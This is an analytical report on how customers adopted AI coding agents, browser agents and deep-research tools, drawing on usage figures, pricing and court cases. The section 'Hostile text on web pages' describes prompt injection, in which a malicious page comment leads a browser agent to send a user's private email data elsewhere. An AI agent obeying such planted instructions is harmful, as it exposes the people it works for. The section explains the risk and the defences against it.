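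The comparison is also not perfectly controlled. Autocomplete has to respond between keystrokes, so it generally needs a smaller and faster model than an agent does. Cursor decides which mode its customers see first. An agent that writes nearly all of someone's code also leaves very few lines for autocomplete to finish, so a programmer might think Tab was excellent and still have no reason to use it.

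Even so, Cursor's customers could use either mode in March 2025, and most used the less autonomous one. Truell attributes the later shift to agents to better models, which let agents keep track of more information, use more tools and carry out longer sequences of actions. Habits changed slowly over the summer of 2025 and then rapidly over the following months, which he connects with the release of Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3 and Composer 1.5.

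That explanation is plausible, though improvements before Opus 4.6 must have caused most of the change. Anthropic released that model only a week before announcing that Claude Code's revenue had already doubled since New Year. Truell also had a product to promote, since Cursor had launched its new cloud agents the day before he published.

Truell expects cloud agents to do the vast majority of development work within a year. As evidence, he reports that they created 35% of the pull requests that Cursor merged into its own code. But the people who build an agent know its weaknesses, can fix them and have every reason to use it, and Truell concedes that the approach is far from standard elsewhere. One developer can work around an unreliable test, but across a large company it can interrupt every agent's run.

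Cursor has also published data from June 2026 on its customers' cloud agents. When a person gave one instruction and never replied, about a third of conversations led to a pull request, and developers merged 67% of those. In conversations of 12 turns or more, more than 80% led to a pull request, and developers merged 59% of those. So 100 single-instruction conversations produced about 22 merged pull requests, while 100 long ones produced at least 47.

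This doesn't establish that cloud agents work better with more supervision, because the long conversations may have been about larger or more important jobs, and some single-turn conversations were probably questions that didn't call for a change. The long conversations also took far more human attention per merged change, yielding roughly four merged changes per 100 turns, compared with 22 for the short ones. A programmer with many small tasks could reasonably give the agent a single instruction for each and accept that most wouldn't lead to a merged change.

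Agents have displaced autocomplete for most of Cursor's customers, but it is still mainly the heaviest users who run several at once. In the most engaged group, 86.6% had started a conversation while another agent was still working, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. Overall use is also concentrated, with the top tenth of users consuming nearly two thirds of all tokens, the units of text that models process.

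### GitHub Copilot and the price of long sessions

GitHub Copilot offers autocomplete, chat, a terminal agent and a cloud agent under one name, and would allow a similar comparison if GitHub published how many customers use each. GitHub (2026) describes Copilot's change from an in-editor assistant into an "agentic platform" and claims that "agentic usage is becoming the default", but doesn't give those counts.

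The totals Microsoft publishes are growing, but none of them separates people who delegate whole features from people who accept an occasional completion. TechSpot's *Satya Nadella argues that Microsoft's AI bet is paying off* reports 4.7 million paying subscribers, 75% more than a year earlier. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) told investors that use of Copilot's terminal agent was nearly doubling every month, and in July Microsoft (2026) reported a total of 50 million Copilot users.

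Costs provide better evidence of the change, because executives have a motive to exaggerate how popular their agents are but much less reason to tell investors that popularity is hurting margins. GitHub says that under Copilot's old pricing, a quick chat question and a coding session lasting several hours could cost the customer the same. GitHub paid for much of the difference until the arrangement was, in its words, "no longer sustainable". Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, listed increased Copilot use among the reasons for a lower gross margin in the company's cloud segment.

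But if customers had been getting long sessions below cost, the discount might explain part of their enthusiasm. GitHub in effect tested this when it began charging by use in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft reported that companies continued to add seats, that usage charges brought in significant revenue and that Copilot revenue "accelerated over 60% quarter-over-quarter". It's unclear whether this means that revenue itself rose 60%, and some of the increase must have come from higher bills for the same work. Still, these results suggest that demand for agents didn't depend entirely on the discount.

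The record of Copilot's cloud agent is less encouraging. According to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), it opened about 45,000 pull requests a week on public GitHub projects in December 2025 and 43,000 in early May 2026, but only about 12,000 by late October. The agent works through its own account, so its pull requests can be counted exactly.

Most of the fall came after GitHub announced the new prices. Customers may have become more careful about what they handed to the agent once every long session appeared on the bill. They may equally have moved to Copilot's terminal agent, whose work is harder to identify, or to a competitor. Public projects also exclude much of what companies do with Copilot. Microsoft's claim that one in three pull requests on GitHub "involves" an agent covers agents from all makers, possibly including those that only review a person's work.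 Whatever the cause, the fall shows that a cloud agent with very wide distribution can decline while the use of agents overall is growing.

### Devin and the claim that more autonomy always wins

In 2024, the start-up Cognition sold Devin as a software engineer that companies could assign whole tasks. Rival tools at the time mostly completed lines of code or answered questions. If more autonomous products always sold better, Devin should have gained on tools that kept the programmer involved, and its early start should have helped.

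Amplifying's counts allow a rough comparison with three other agents. Pull requests are a better unit than commits (the smaller saved steps that make up a change) because one pull request is roughly one task. Claude Code averages more than 42 commits per pull request and Devin only 2.5, so counting commits would greatly inflate Claude Code's lead. Relative growth in the table is ω in the Price equation, calculated as if these four agents were the whole market.

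| Agent | Pull requests per week, September 2025 | Late October 2026 | Growth | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7,700 | 1.6 million | 208× | 9.9 |
| Codex (cloud) | 82,000 | 318,000 | 3.9× | 0.18 |
| Jules | 2,600 | 23,134 | 8.9× | 0.42 |
| Devin | 680 | 10,623 | 15.6× | 0.74 |

Claude Code, which usually works beside the programmer, went from 8% of the four agents' combined output to 82%. The cloud agents all grew, but more slowly than the group as a whole. Devin's result depends on when it is measured, because its output had just fallen 45% in four weeks. A month earlier, its growth would have been about 1.35 times the group's, enough to gain share. Devin kept a very small share of a market that grew about 21-fold, and it never came close to leading.

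The counts are not equally reliable. Devin's is exact, Claude Code's depends on a line of text that the agent adds to its pull requests, and Codex's is inferred and covers only its cloud service. A separate sample of 1,805 recent public pull requests gives some support to the size of Claude Code's lead, since 19.4% carried its mark and 1.2% carried Cursor's. But only 21% carried any agent's mark, which leaves little room for the table's figure for Codex, a fifth of Claude Code's volume, so the Codex count may well be too high. Programmers who moved from Codex in the cloud to Codex on their own machines would also drop out of the table.

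Public code probably understates Devin's use in particular, because Cognition sells mainly to companies, whose projects are private. Amplifying estimates about $1,205 of annual revenue for each of Devin's roughly 408,000 public commits, which implies a run rate near $490 million. Amplifying takes its revenue figures from other sources and rates its confidence in each. The same calculation for Claude Code gives about $2.5 billion, which matches Anthropic's figure from February and suggests that Amplifying had nothing newer. If the estimate for Devin is right, Devin was earning about a fifth as much as Claude Code was in February, despite its tiny share of public code.

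In Amplifying's samples, Devin averaged 10.3 pull requests per user, compared with 1.4 for Claude Code. Jules, built for the same kind of delegation as Devin, averaged 9.2. Full delegation seems to suit a fairly small group who have a lot of work to hand over.

The agents also differ in how often someone checks their work. Amplifying examined 268 merged pull requests in projects that belonged to an organisation or had attracted some public interest, and found that someone other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. Nearly all of Cursor's and Copilot's had such a reviewer, but most of Codex's and Devin's did not. In this small sample, freedom from review does not predict which agent gets more use. Codex produces about 30 times as many public pull requests as Devin, though both get little review, and Cursor's cloud agents produce ten times as many as Copilot's, though both are usually reviewed.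 A pull request with no other reviewer may still have been checked, since the person who assigned the task may have read the result before merging it.

Cognition, which makes Devin, now also owns Windsurf, a code editor in which programmers work alongside the AI. Cursor began as an editor and has since added cloud agents, as has GitHub Copilot. Companies that started with one kind of product now sell both, which suggests that customers don't consistently want either the most autonomy available or the least.

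### Did supervised agents win because of the supervision?

The products that overtook Devin may have done so because programmers like to stay in control, or because the models of 2024 were too weak for the job Cognition gave them.

Weak models could produce this result even without any preference for control. In an invented example, a programmer needs two hours to do a job by hand. Handing it to an agent takes the programmer half an hour to write the instructions and check the result, but if the agent fails, the programmer still has to do the job by hand. Supervising the agent as it works takes one hour and always succeeds, because the programmer corrects its mistakes.

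If the agent working alone succeeds with probability p, full delegation takes an average of

0.5 + 2 × (1 − p) hours

At a success rate of 15%, delegating the task to an unattended agent takes an expected 2.2 hours, longer than doing it without AI. Delegation is faster than working by hand above 25%, but faster than supervising an agent only above 75%. Between those rates, an unattended agent is useful but still the wrong choice. As models improve, the same programmer with the same preferences would move from working by hand to supervising an agent, and only later to leaving it unattended.

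Cursor's history fits well with the explanation that programmers held back from agents because the agents were unreliable. Its customers used autocomplete at first, switched to supervised agents when the models got better, and have begun to run some agents in the cloud. The growing share of Codex users who run several tasks at once also fits, as does Devin's growth since 2025. If programmers simply disliked giving up control, better models should not have changed their behaviour so much.

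Weak models are a poorer explanation for why Devin later trailed Claude Code. By autumn 2026 Cognition, Devin's maker, could buy far better models than in 2024, yet Claude Code still produced about 150 times as many public pull requests as Devin. Some of the difference surely comes from price, the fact that Anthropic makes its own models, and Devin's focus on private companies.

Claude Code also lets customers decide how much autonomy to allow. A new user can approve every command, then turn on auto-approve for routine jobs and keep the prompts for risky ones. Customers had to trust the early Devin much more before they had seen how often it failed. In the example above, a programmer who does not yet know p can learn it by using the supervised agent without losing much, whereas the buyer of a fully autonomous agent has to learn it through failed jobs.

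The evidence from coding therefore supports the claim that markets reward some autonomy over none, but counts against the claim that they always reward more of it. It is much weaker evidence on whether customers value supervision for its own sake. Testing that would require comparing two agents with the same model, price and maker, only one of which could be interrupted, at a time when both succeeded often enough that users rarely needed to interrupt.

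## How did the first computer-use and browser agents fare?

Most of what a coding agent needs is in text files on the programmer's machine, which it can read and change directly, while a browser agent has to use websites that other companies designed for people. The potential market for browser agents is much larger, since far more people shop online and fill in forms than write software. But by December 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas, and Google had closed Project Mariner. Perplexity, an AI search company, still offered its browser, Comet.

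### How an agent operates a screen

Comet includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* describes how it looks for a product on Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser, sends it to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. It carries them out, takes another screenshot and continues. ChatGPT agent, Project Mariner and Anthropic's computer use also worked from screenshots.

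Software can instead give the model the page's underlying code, which lists its buttons, links and text boxes. The model can then identify a button by name rather than judge its position from a picture. But the code of a modern page can be very long, and it may not show what a person would see at a glance, such as a pop-up covering the button.

Nearly every action requires the model to look at the page again. If each cycle takes five seconds, a 30-step task takes two and a half minutes and a 250-step task takes about 21. The model can also click the wrong thing at any step, and small errors compound over a long task. Unlike a coding agent, a browser agent has no automatic test to catch mistakes such as booking the wrong date.

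Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser*, written the day Atlas came out, complains of the agent's "excruciating slowness". It describes the AI companies' vision as an agent that books holidays and orders groceries worse and more slowly than the user could. These were one journalist's impressions after a few hours, but Ars Technica also found that the agent's tasks tended to stop early.

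An agent's slowness matters much less if the user doesn't have to watch it work. Suppose a grocery order takes ten minutes by hand and twenty with an agent. A user who can give a one-minute instruction and leave saves nine minutes of attention, but one who has to watch spends 21 minutes on a ten-minute job.

The early agents often needed someone nearby. ChatGPT agent asked for approvals, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* also describes a "watch mode" that required supervision on certain sites. When a site needed a login, the agent stopped so that the user could take over the browser and enter the password. These precautions made the agent safer but used up some of the time it was supposed to save. A customer might have given up on it because it had too little autonomy or because it was too unreliable to be given more, and usage figures would look the same in both cases.

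### The fall of ChatGPT agent

Operator lasted about six months as a separate product before OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The new agent could take on jobs such as building a financial model or buying the ingredients for a dinner party.

The usage figures for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent come from The Information, which attributes them to one unnamed person with knowledge of the project. Weekly use peaked around the launch, when four million people, about 11% of ChatGPT's 35 million paying users at the time, gave the agent a task. A few months later the number was below one million, which would be less than 3% of paying users if their total had stayed the same. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from selling agents, to $1.4 billion.

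The agent also missed an internal goal of reaching 10% of ChatGPT's weekly active users, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. About 680 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so the goal required about 68 million agent users. OpenAI offered the agent only on paid plans, and even if every paying customer had used it every week, it would have reached only about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI could have met the goal only by opening the agent to free users, which it may have planned to do later.

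The fall from four million to under one million is more informative because several of the usual explanations don't fit it. Price is an unlikely cause, since the agent came with subscriptions that people already had. Poor distribution is also unlikely, since 35 million people could select the agent from a menu in an app they used every week. OpenAI limited most customers to 40 agent requests a month, which would have frustrated anyone who wanted to use it all day, but someone who used it once a week would have needed only four or five requests a month and still counted as a weekly user.

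The person who spoke to The Information said people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some customers did not know the agent existed, and that speed, reliability and security problems "didn't help". Not knowing about the agent can explain why some 31 million subscribers weren't using it even at its peak, but not why most of the people who had tried it stopped.

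The name "ChatGPT agent" probably made matters worse. The Decoder points out that ChatGPT could already browse, write code and analyse images without this mode, and that OpenAI had previously called Deep Research an agent. ChatGPT agent's distinguishing feature was its virtual browser, which the name didn't mention. Experience with chatbots may not have helped customers much. In the usability study *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people tried tasks with Operator or Manus, a rival agent. Most used generative AI frequently, but all were new to agents that carry out tasks in several steps.

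ChatGPT agent is the clearest case so far of customers trying an agent and going back to a less autonomous product. Both were available in the same app on the same subscription, and most people who tried the agent did not keep using it every week. This counts against the claim that some autonomy always beats none, but it does not refute Gwern's version, which makes an exception for agents that are considerably worse. The reported problems with speed and reliability suggest that ChatGPT agent may have been considerably worse, although nobody has published error rates for the tasks its users gave it.

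OpenAI responded by making narrower agents. One was Shopping Research, a product recommender that The Decoder considers essentially Deep Research for shoppers. Customers could understand what it was for, and its developers could make it more reliable because it had fewer jobs to do. It could also do much less on a customer's behalf than an agent that could fill a basket. OpenAI did not abandon general-purpose agents, however. According to its help page, ChatGPT agent is no longer available, and customers are directed to ChatGPT Work for long tasks and to a cloud browser inside ChatGPT for work on websites.

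### Atlas, Mariner and the features that outlived them

On 21 October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser for Macs with ChatGPT beside every page. Free users could download it, and paying customers could also switch on an agent mode, which OpenAI labelled a preview. So a person could use Atlas every day without using the agent.

The agent in ChatGPT Atlas had quite narrow access. According to OpenAI's release notes, it couldn't download files, run code in the browser, open other programs or use saved passwords. Users could also run it logged out of all their accounts. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reduced the agent's "laziness" on tedious jobs, such as going through hundreds of emails. Earlier that month it had changed how Atlas switched between chat and agent mode, so that fewer people would accidentally get stuck sending chat messages to the agent. Some of the agent's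 recorded use must therefore have come from people who only wanted to chat.

Atlas's release notes list no update after 10 March 2026. Four months later, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August. OpenAI has not published usage figures, so it is unknown how many people used the browser. According to BGR, James Sun of OpenAI said that getting people to change browsers had proved much harder than building the features into the browser they already used. He added that OpenAI's strengths were its models and agents, not browser development.

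Sun's explanation has independent support, which matters because a company closing a product has reason to choose a flattering explanation. On launch day, Platformer couldn't see why most people would leave Chrome for Atlas, which closely resembled it. It noted that Arc, an earlier alternative browser with years of work behind it, had barely passed a million downloads in Apple's App Store. If Sun is right, Atlas failed mainly as a browser, and we can learn little from its failure about demand for the agent inside it.

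OpenAI withdrew Atlas but moved its agent's functions into the ChatGPT app, a Chrome extension, and Codex. OpenAI says the app's agentic browsing supports downloads and account logins, whereas Atlas's agent could not download anything. The agent therefore gained autonomy, at least in its scope of access.

Google followed a similar course. On 28 January 2026 it announced auto browse, which lets its Gemini assistant open and click through websites in Chrome. Bloomberg Government's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reports that testers had used it to schedule appointments and fill in tedious forms. A little over three months later, Google shut down Project Mariner, an experimental agent that did the same kind of work. Digital Trends' *Google pulls the plug on Project Mariner* (2026) and Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI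 agent race shifts gears* (2026) report that Google was moving Mariner's technology into the Gemini API, which developers use to access its models. Digital Trends reports that the technology was also going into Gemini Agent. Anthropic also went on to offer a browser agent as a Chrome extension.

This pattern shows that the companies still thought browser agents were worth building, but not that customers used them, because a feature inside Chrome reaches a huge number of people whether or not they want it. Evidence of demand would have to come from data on what people did with browser agents once they had them.

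### What Comet's users asked it to do

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) covers people who used Perplexity's Comet browser on desktop computers between 9 July and 22 October 2025. Five of the six authors worked at Perplexity, which supplied the data, and the sixth was at Harvard. Overall trends come from millions of users and hundreds of millions of queries. To measure the mix of tasks, the researchers classified all the requests made to the agent by a random sample of 100,000 of its users.

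The definition of agent use is fairly strict. A query counts as agentic if the agent takes control of the browser or acts on an outside application, such as an email program. Searching the web for an answer doesn't count, and neither do the sample requests Comet shows new users. But the user did not always decide to use the agent, because Perplexity's software predicts from each query whether the agent should take over. About a tenth of the queries it identifies as agent tasks are misclassified.

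Personal use made up 55% of agentic queries, professional use 30% and educational use 16%. Productivity was the largest topic at 36%, followed by learning (21%), media (16%) and shopping (10%). The study divides these topics into 90 tasks, and the ten most common account for 55% of queries.

| Task | Share of agentic queries |
|---|---|
| Help with course exercises | 9.4% |
| Summarise or analyse research information | 6.7% |
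| Create or edit documents and forms | 6.6% |
| Search for or filter products | 6.4% |
| Search for or filter research information | 6.0% |
| Summarise or analyse product information | 5.2% |
| Manage account settings and profiles | 4.3% |
| Summarise or analyse course materials | 3.7% |
| Navigate courses | 3.3% |
| Search social media posts and messages | 3.3% |

Six of these ten tasks, which together account for about 31% of queries, consist of finding or summarising information. The agent clicks through pages to do them, but the user still receives something to read. Only two of the ten, editing documents and managing settings, clearly involve changing something. Buying a product is not in the top ten, so it featured in fewer than 3.3% of queries. Comet's early users wanted an agent that could operate a browser, but they often used it much as they might have used a deep-research tool.

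Coursework is prominent partly because Perplexity gave university students access to Comet in September 2025, a month before everyone else, and promoted it on campuses at the start of the autumn term.

Yang and colleagues do not report retention, the share of users who kept using the agent. They describe its uses as "sticky", but they mean that a person's next request tends to be on the same topic as the last. They count anyone who made at least one agentic query as an "adopter". They also compare adoption between groups without giving the overall share of Comet users who tried the agent.

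Their figures allow a rough check on whether early users left. People who had access before Comet opened to everyone on 2 October made about 67% of all agentic queries, and later arrivals made 33%. About half of all queries came after that date. If later arrivals made 33 of those 50 percentage points, early users made the other 17 in the last three weeks, or almost 6 points a week, compared with an average of about 4 over the previous twelve weeks. That earlier average includes weeks before most of them had access, and a few heavy users could account for the increase even if many others quit. Still, the figures don't show a decline like ChatGPT agent's.

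Users who got access in July, either by paying $200 a month or from a waiting list, made about 1.8 times as many agentic queries per day of access as the October group. Their total per person was nine times as high, but they had also had access for about five times as long.

Perplexity also gave Comet's agent more freedom than OpenAI gave its own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the features of agents on the market, gives Comet its highest autonomy rating, levels 4 to 5. Once a user starts a task, Comet proceeds without the approval steps that ChatGPT agent required for sensitive operations. The more autonomous product survived, as the claim that markets reward autonomy would predict. But this is only one pair of products, and they differed in many other ways. For example, Comet was central to Perplexity's business, while OpenAI could withdraw a browser and put its features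 elsewhere.

### Hostile text on web pages

A browser agent uses the same model to read its user's request and the contents of web pages. If someone hides an instruction in a page, the model may follow it as if it came from the user, which is called prompt injection. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the agent to use their calendar and recent emails to find a restaurant for a group dinner. During the search, the agent finds a malicious comment written to make it take private information from the user's email and send it elsewhere.

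The danger grows with autonomy. An agent that only summarises a page can be tricked into giving a bad summary, but one logged into an email account can be tricked into revealing the account's contents. Coding agents face the same problem when they read material from outside a project, but most of a browser agent's work involves reading text written by strangers.

OpenAI's defences in ChatGPT agent included monitoring for injected instructions and blocking some websites, but the company acknowledged that they did not eliminate the risk. It advised customers to connect only the applications a task required, avoid sensitive logins and not give open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything", though a person might ask something close to that of a human assistant. A customer who followed this advice would have had a safer agent, but one with less access and discretion.

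The programmer Simon Willison thought Atlas's main defence was expecting users to watch the agent carefully at all times. He said he would not trust any of these products until security researchers had tested them thoroughly. Platformer notes that Anthropic relied on the same defence for its Chrome agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but found no safety evaluation specific to Comet's agent and no outside testing.

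It's hard to tell how many ordinary customers stayed away because of security concerns. The Decoder lists security among the problems that hurt ChatGPT agent but doesn't say how much it mattered. Many of Comet's early users connected it to their email, and email services accounted for 11% of the agent's queries, the second-largest share.

Browsers also raise simpler questions of trust. Two Californians sued Perplexity in November 2026, alleging that Comet kept sending the company the address of every page they visited after they had turned off its access to their browsing history. The claim concerns ordinary browsing, not the agent. No court has ruled on it, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*.

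### Websites that refuse agents

Unlike coding agents, which edit their customers' own files, shopping agents have to use other companies' websites, and those companies may not want them there. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly entering customers' private accounts through its Comet browser and of ignoring repeated requests to stop. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to keep Amazon's customers from using Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

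In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon, finding that Perplexity had probably broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the decision meant that an agent might break the law by entering an account when the website prohibited it, even with the account holder's permission.

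The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed this on 4 August. It reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The user starts the task, and the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back directions but never contact Amazon. The court observed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). The same product has the highest autonomy rating in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. The two descriptions are compatible because the index rates how little approval Comet seeks during a task, while the court considered who starts the task and where the instructions come from.

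The ruling may help other agents less. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* notes that the court expressly limited the ruling to the facts before it. ChatGPT agent worked in a virtual browser on remote computers, and OpenAI's newer cloud browser seems to work similarly. With this design, the agent's maker does contact the shop, so the court's reasoning might not apply. But a remote browser also lets an agent keep working after its user closes the laptop.

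On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's earlier opinion that a ban "would impair consumer choice". On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law instead of hacking law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

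Amazon had also just blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse could not see passwords. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its shopping pages.

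At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one of the amended claims might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Perplexity is no longer under the original ban but is still a defendant. Amazon can try to block agents by technical means whatever the courts decide.

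Resistance from websites could hold back browser agents even if customers wanted them and they worked perfectly. Five sites or groups of sites, led by Google's document tools, email services and LinkedIn, accounted for 43% of Comet's agentic queries, so a few companies could shut an agent out of much of its work. Amazon alone accounted for 3.5%. But this resistance is a poor explanation for ChatGPT agent's decline. Neither The Information nor The Decoder lists blocked websites among the reasons, and most of the decline came before the March injunction.

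### What benchmarks measure in late 2026

A benchmark gives different agents the same tasks and scores the results, so it should help show whether the early products failed because they were unreliable. The original OSWorld, a widely used benchmark for computer-use agents, has 369 tasks that take fewer than 30 steps on average. *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026) introduced a much harder version with 108 workflows, which average more than 250 steps and mostly require information from two or more applications. The median workflow takes a person about 1.6 hours.

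Researchers moved to longer tasks partly because short ones had become less informative. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that specialised agents have reached a "saturation point" on the simpler, single-app tasks in AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark. On OSWorld 2.0's longer workflows, agents fail in ways a short task would rarely expose. They lose track of conditions in the request or information they found earlier, miss things the screen does not show, and fail to check their results.

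*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests a system for running agents on long tasks, explains that OSWorld 2.0 has two measures. Binary accuracy counts only tasks with a perfect score, while partial accuracy is the average score over all 108 tasks, with credit for partly completed work. An agent that completed nine tenths of every task would score 90% on partial accuracy and zero on binary accuracy. Which measure matters depends on the job, since a spreadsheet that is nine tenths tidied may be useful, but a trip booked with flights and no hotel could be worse than no booking.

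Some tasks also require a person's permission or extra information, which a simulated user provides. *LongHorizon-Harness* used the same model for that user, the benchmark's evaluator and the agent. A real customer might have answered less helpfully, and an evaluator may be lenient toward mistakes it would have made itself.

OSWorld 2.0 runs on 31 websites that the researchers host themselves, which makes the test repeatable, since a real shop might change its layout between attempts. But the copies have no owner who wants to keep agents out, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent could do the same work on Amazon.

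The newer benchmarks also depend less on clicking. WeaveBench's 114 tasks combine graphical screens with typed commands, code and browsing. *LongHorizon-Harness* gave its agent a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard. Such an agent can open a file with one command instead of finding its icon in a screenshot, and can reserve clicking, which is slower, for programs and websites that offer no alternative.

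## What happened to deep-research tools?

A deep-research tool may open as many web pages as a browser agent, but it only has to read them. If it misunderstands a page, the user gets a worse report, whereas a browser agent might order the wrong groceries. OpenAI withdrew Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas, but in late 2026 it still offered deep research and had added it to two other products.

### From question to report

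Citron (2024), in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, describes how Google's version would help a graduate student who wants to understand trends in sensors for self-driving cars. The tool drafts a research plan, which the student can revise or approve. It then searches the web for a few minutes, using useful findings to start new searches, and writes a report with links to its sources.

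OpenAI's tool took 5 to 30 minutes, according to *Introducing deep research* (2025), and users could leave and be notified when it finished. OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The tasks required a web browser and short programs for analysing data. The model learned from these tasks to plan a search, backtrack and change direction when it found something unexpected.

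Google advertised that its deep-research tool could do hours of research in minutes. According to a footnote, it compared the time the tool took to produce a report with the time a person would need to read every page the tool opened. A person would probably have skipped many of those pages, so the comparison likely overstates the time saved. It also leaves out the time needed to read the report. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) examined 100 reports from each of several tools and found that OpenAI's averaged 5,000 to 7,000 tokens and Gemini's more than 9,000. If a token is about three quarters of a word, an OpenAI report takes roughly 15 to 20 minutes to read, not counting any time spent checking it.

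### From $200 a month to free

Google launched Deep Research on 11 December 2024 for subscribers to its paid Gemini Advanced plan, and extended it to business and education customers on that plan on 20 February 2025 (Google, 2025). OpenAI released its tool on 2 February 2025, at first only to customers paying $200 a month, who could make 100 queries a month. OpenAI explained that each query needed a lot of computing power.

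Perplexity launched its own Deep Research on 14 February. Anyone could make five queries a day for free, and paying customers could make 500, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has its own ‘Deep Research’ tool now too* (2025). The free allowance came to about 150 queries a month, more than OpenAI's $200 plan offered. Anthropic followed on 15 April with Research, an early test version for three of the company's more expensive plans in the United States, Japan and Brazil, according to Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025).

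OpenAI's query limits changed quickly. The table combines figures from OpenAI, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Plus just got a huge deep research upgrade* and The Decoder's *Deep research feature now available to free ChatGPT users*. The last column divides the subscription price by the quota, which assumes the customer used every query and nothing else in the plan.

| Date in 2025 | Plan | Queries a month | Price per query |
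|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Pro, $200 | 100 | $2.00 |
| 25 February | Pro, $200 | 120 | $1.67 |
| 25 February | Plus, $20 | 10 | $2.00 |
| 24 April | Pro, $200 | 250 (125 of them lightweight) | $0.80 |
| 24 April | Plus, $20 | 25 (15 of them lightweight) | $0.80 |
| 24 April | Free | 5 (all lightweight) | $0 |

OpenAI took 23 days to bring deep research to its $20 Plus plan, but Plus customers paid the same $2 per query that Pro customers had paid at launch. The price fell to 80 cents only when OpenAI added a lightweight version that ran on a smaller model. Plus customers still got ten full reports a month.

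Google went further and had made Gemini's tool free to all users by the time Anthropic lengthened its own tool's searches, according to Reed's *Claude's research feature can now spend 45 minutes looking for answers*. Free ChatGPT accounts still included deep research in August 2026, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), but OpenAI no longer published the exact limits, so nobody outside the company can extend the table.

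On launch day, OpenAI said it expected to offer the tool to Plus customers in about a month and to release a cheaper version based on a smaller model. It then did roughly what it had planned, so we can infer little from the price cuts about how many customers wanted the tool, how many would pay $200 for it, or whether competitors forced OpenAI to lower the price. Perplexity's generous free allowance may have affected the size of OpenAI's quotas, but OpenAI has not said so.

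### No published count of users

None of the four companies appears to have published how many people use its deep-research tool or how many keep using it. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, based on 1.5 million conversations, describes seeking information as an everyday use, but someone who wants information may not want to wait 20 minutes for a report and spend another 20 reading it. Demand may also become harder to measure. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, since September 2026 customers have been able to run deep research inside ChatGPT Work and Codex, where it draws on their general allowance.

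Some public data exist for Asta, a research tool for scientists with one mode that finds papers and another that writes a report answering a question. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) finds that as people made more queries, they clicked more within the written reports and less within the lists of papers. Experienced users may have found the reports more useful. However, users had to click to open most sections of a report, whereas they could read a list of papers without clicking. People who disliked the reports may also have stopped using them, leaving only the enthusiasts among the experienced users.

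How quickly companies copied one another is weak evidence of demand. Willison (2025) observed that the Google, OpenAI and Perplexity products all did effectively the same thing. Perplexity launched only 12 days after OpenAI, too soon for anyone to know whether OpenAI's customers would keep using deep research. The fast copying shows that the tools were fairly easy to build and that several companies expected people to want them. The same companies also built browser agents, yet ChatGPT agent lost three quarters of its weekly users within months, according to The Decoder.

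OpenAI's decision to keep deep research is somewhat better evidence. In July 2025 it put a more powerful version, with a visual browser, into ChatGPT agent, but left the original in ChatGPT's tools menu. Customers could therefore choose, on the same subscription, between a tool that only did research and an agent that could also act. OpenAI later withdrew the agent and kept the research tool. It would have had little reason to keep the tool, or to add it to Work and Codex, if hardly anyone used it. But a research tool may also be cheaper to maintain and pose fewer security problems, so its survival does not show that it was more popular than the agent.

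### How accurate are the reports?

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes between citations to pages that don't exist and citations to real pages that don't support the claim. A reader can tell that a page is missing by clicking the link, but has to read a real page to check whether it supports the claim.

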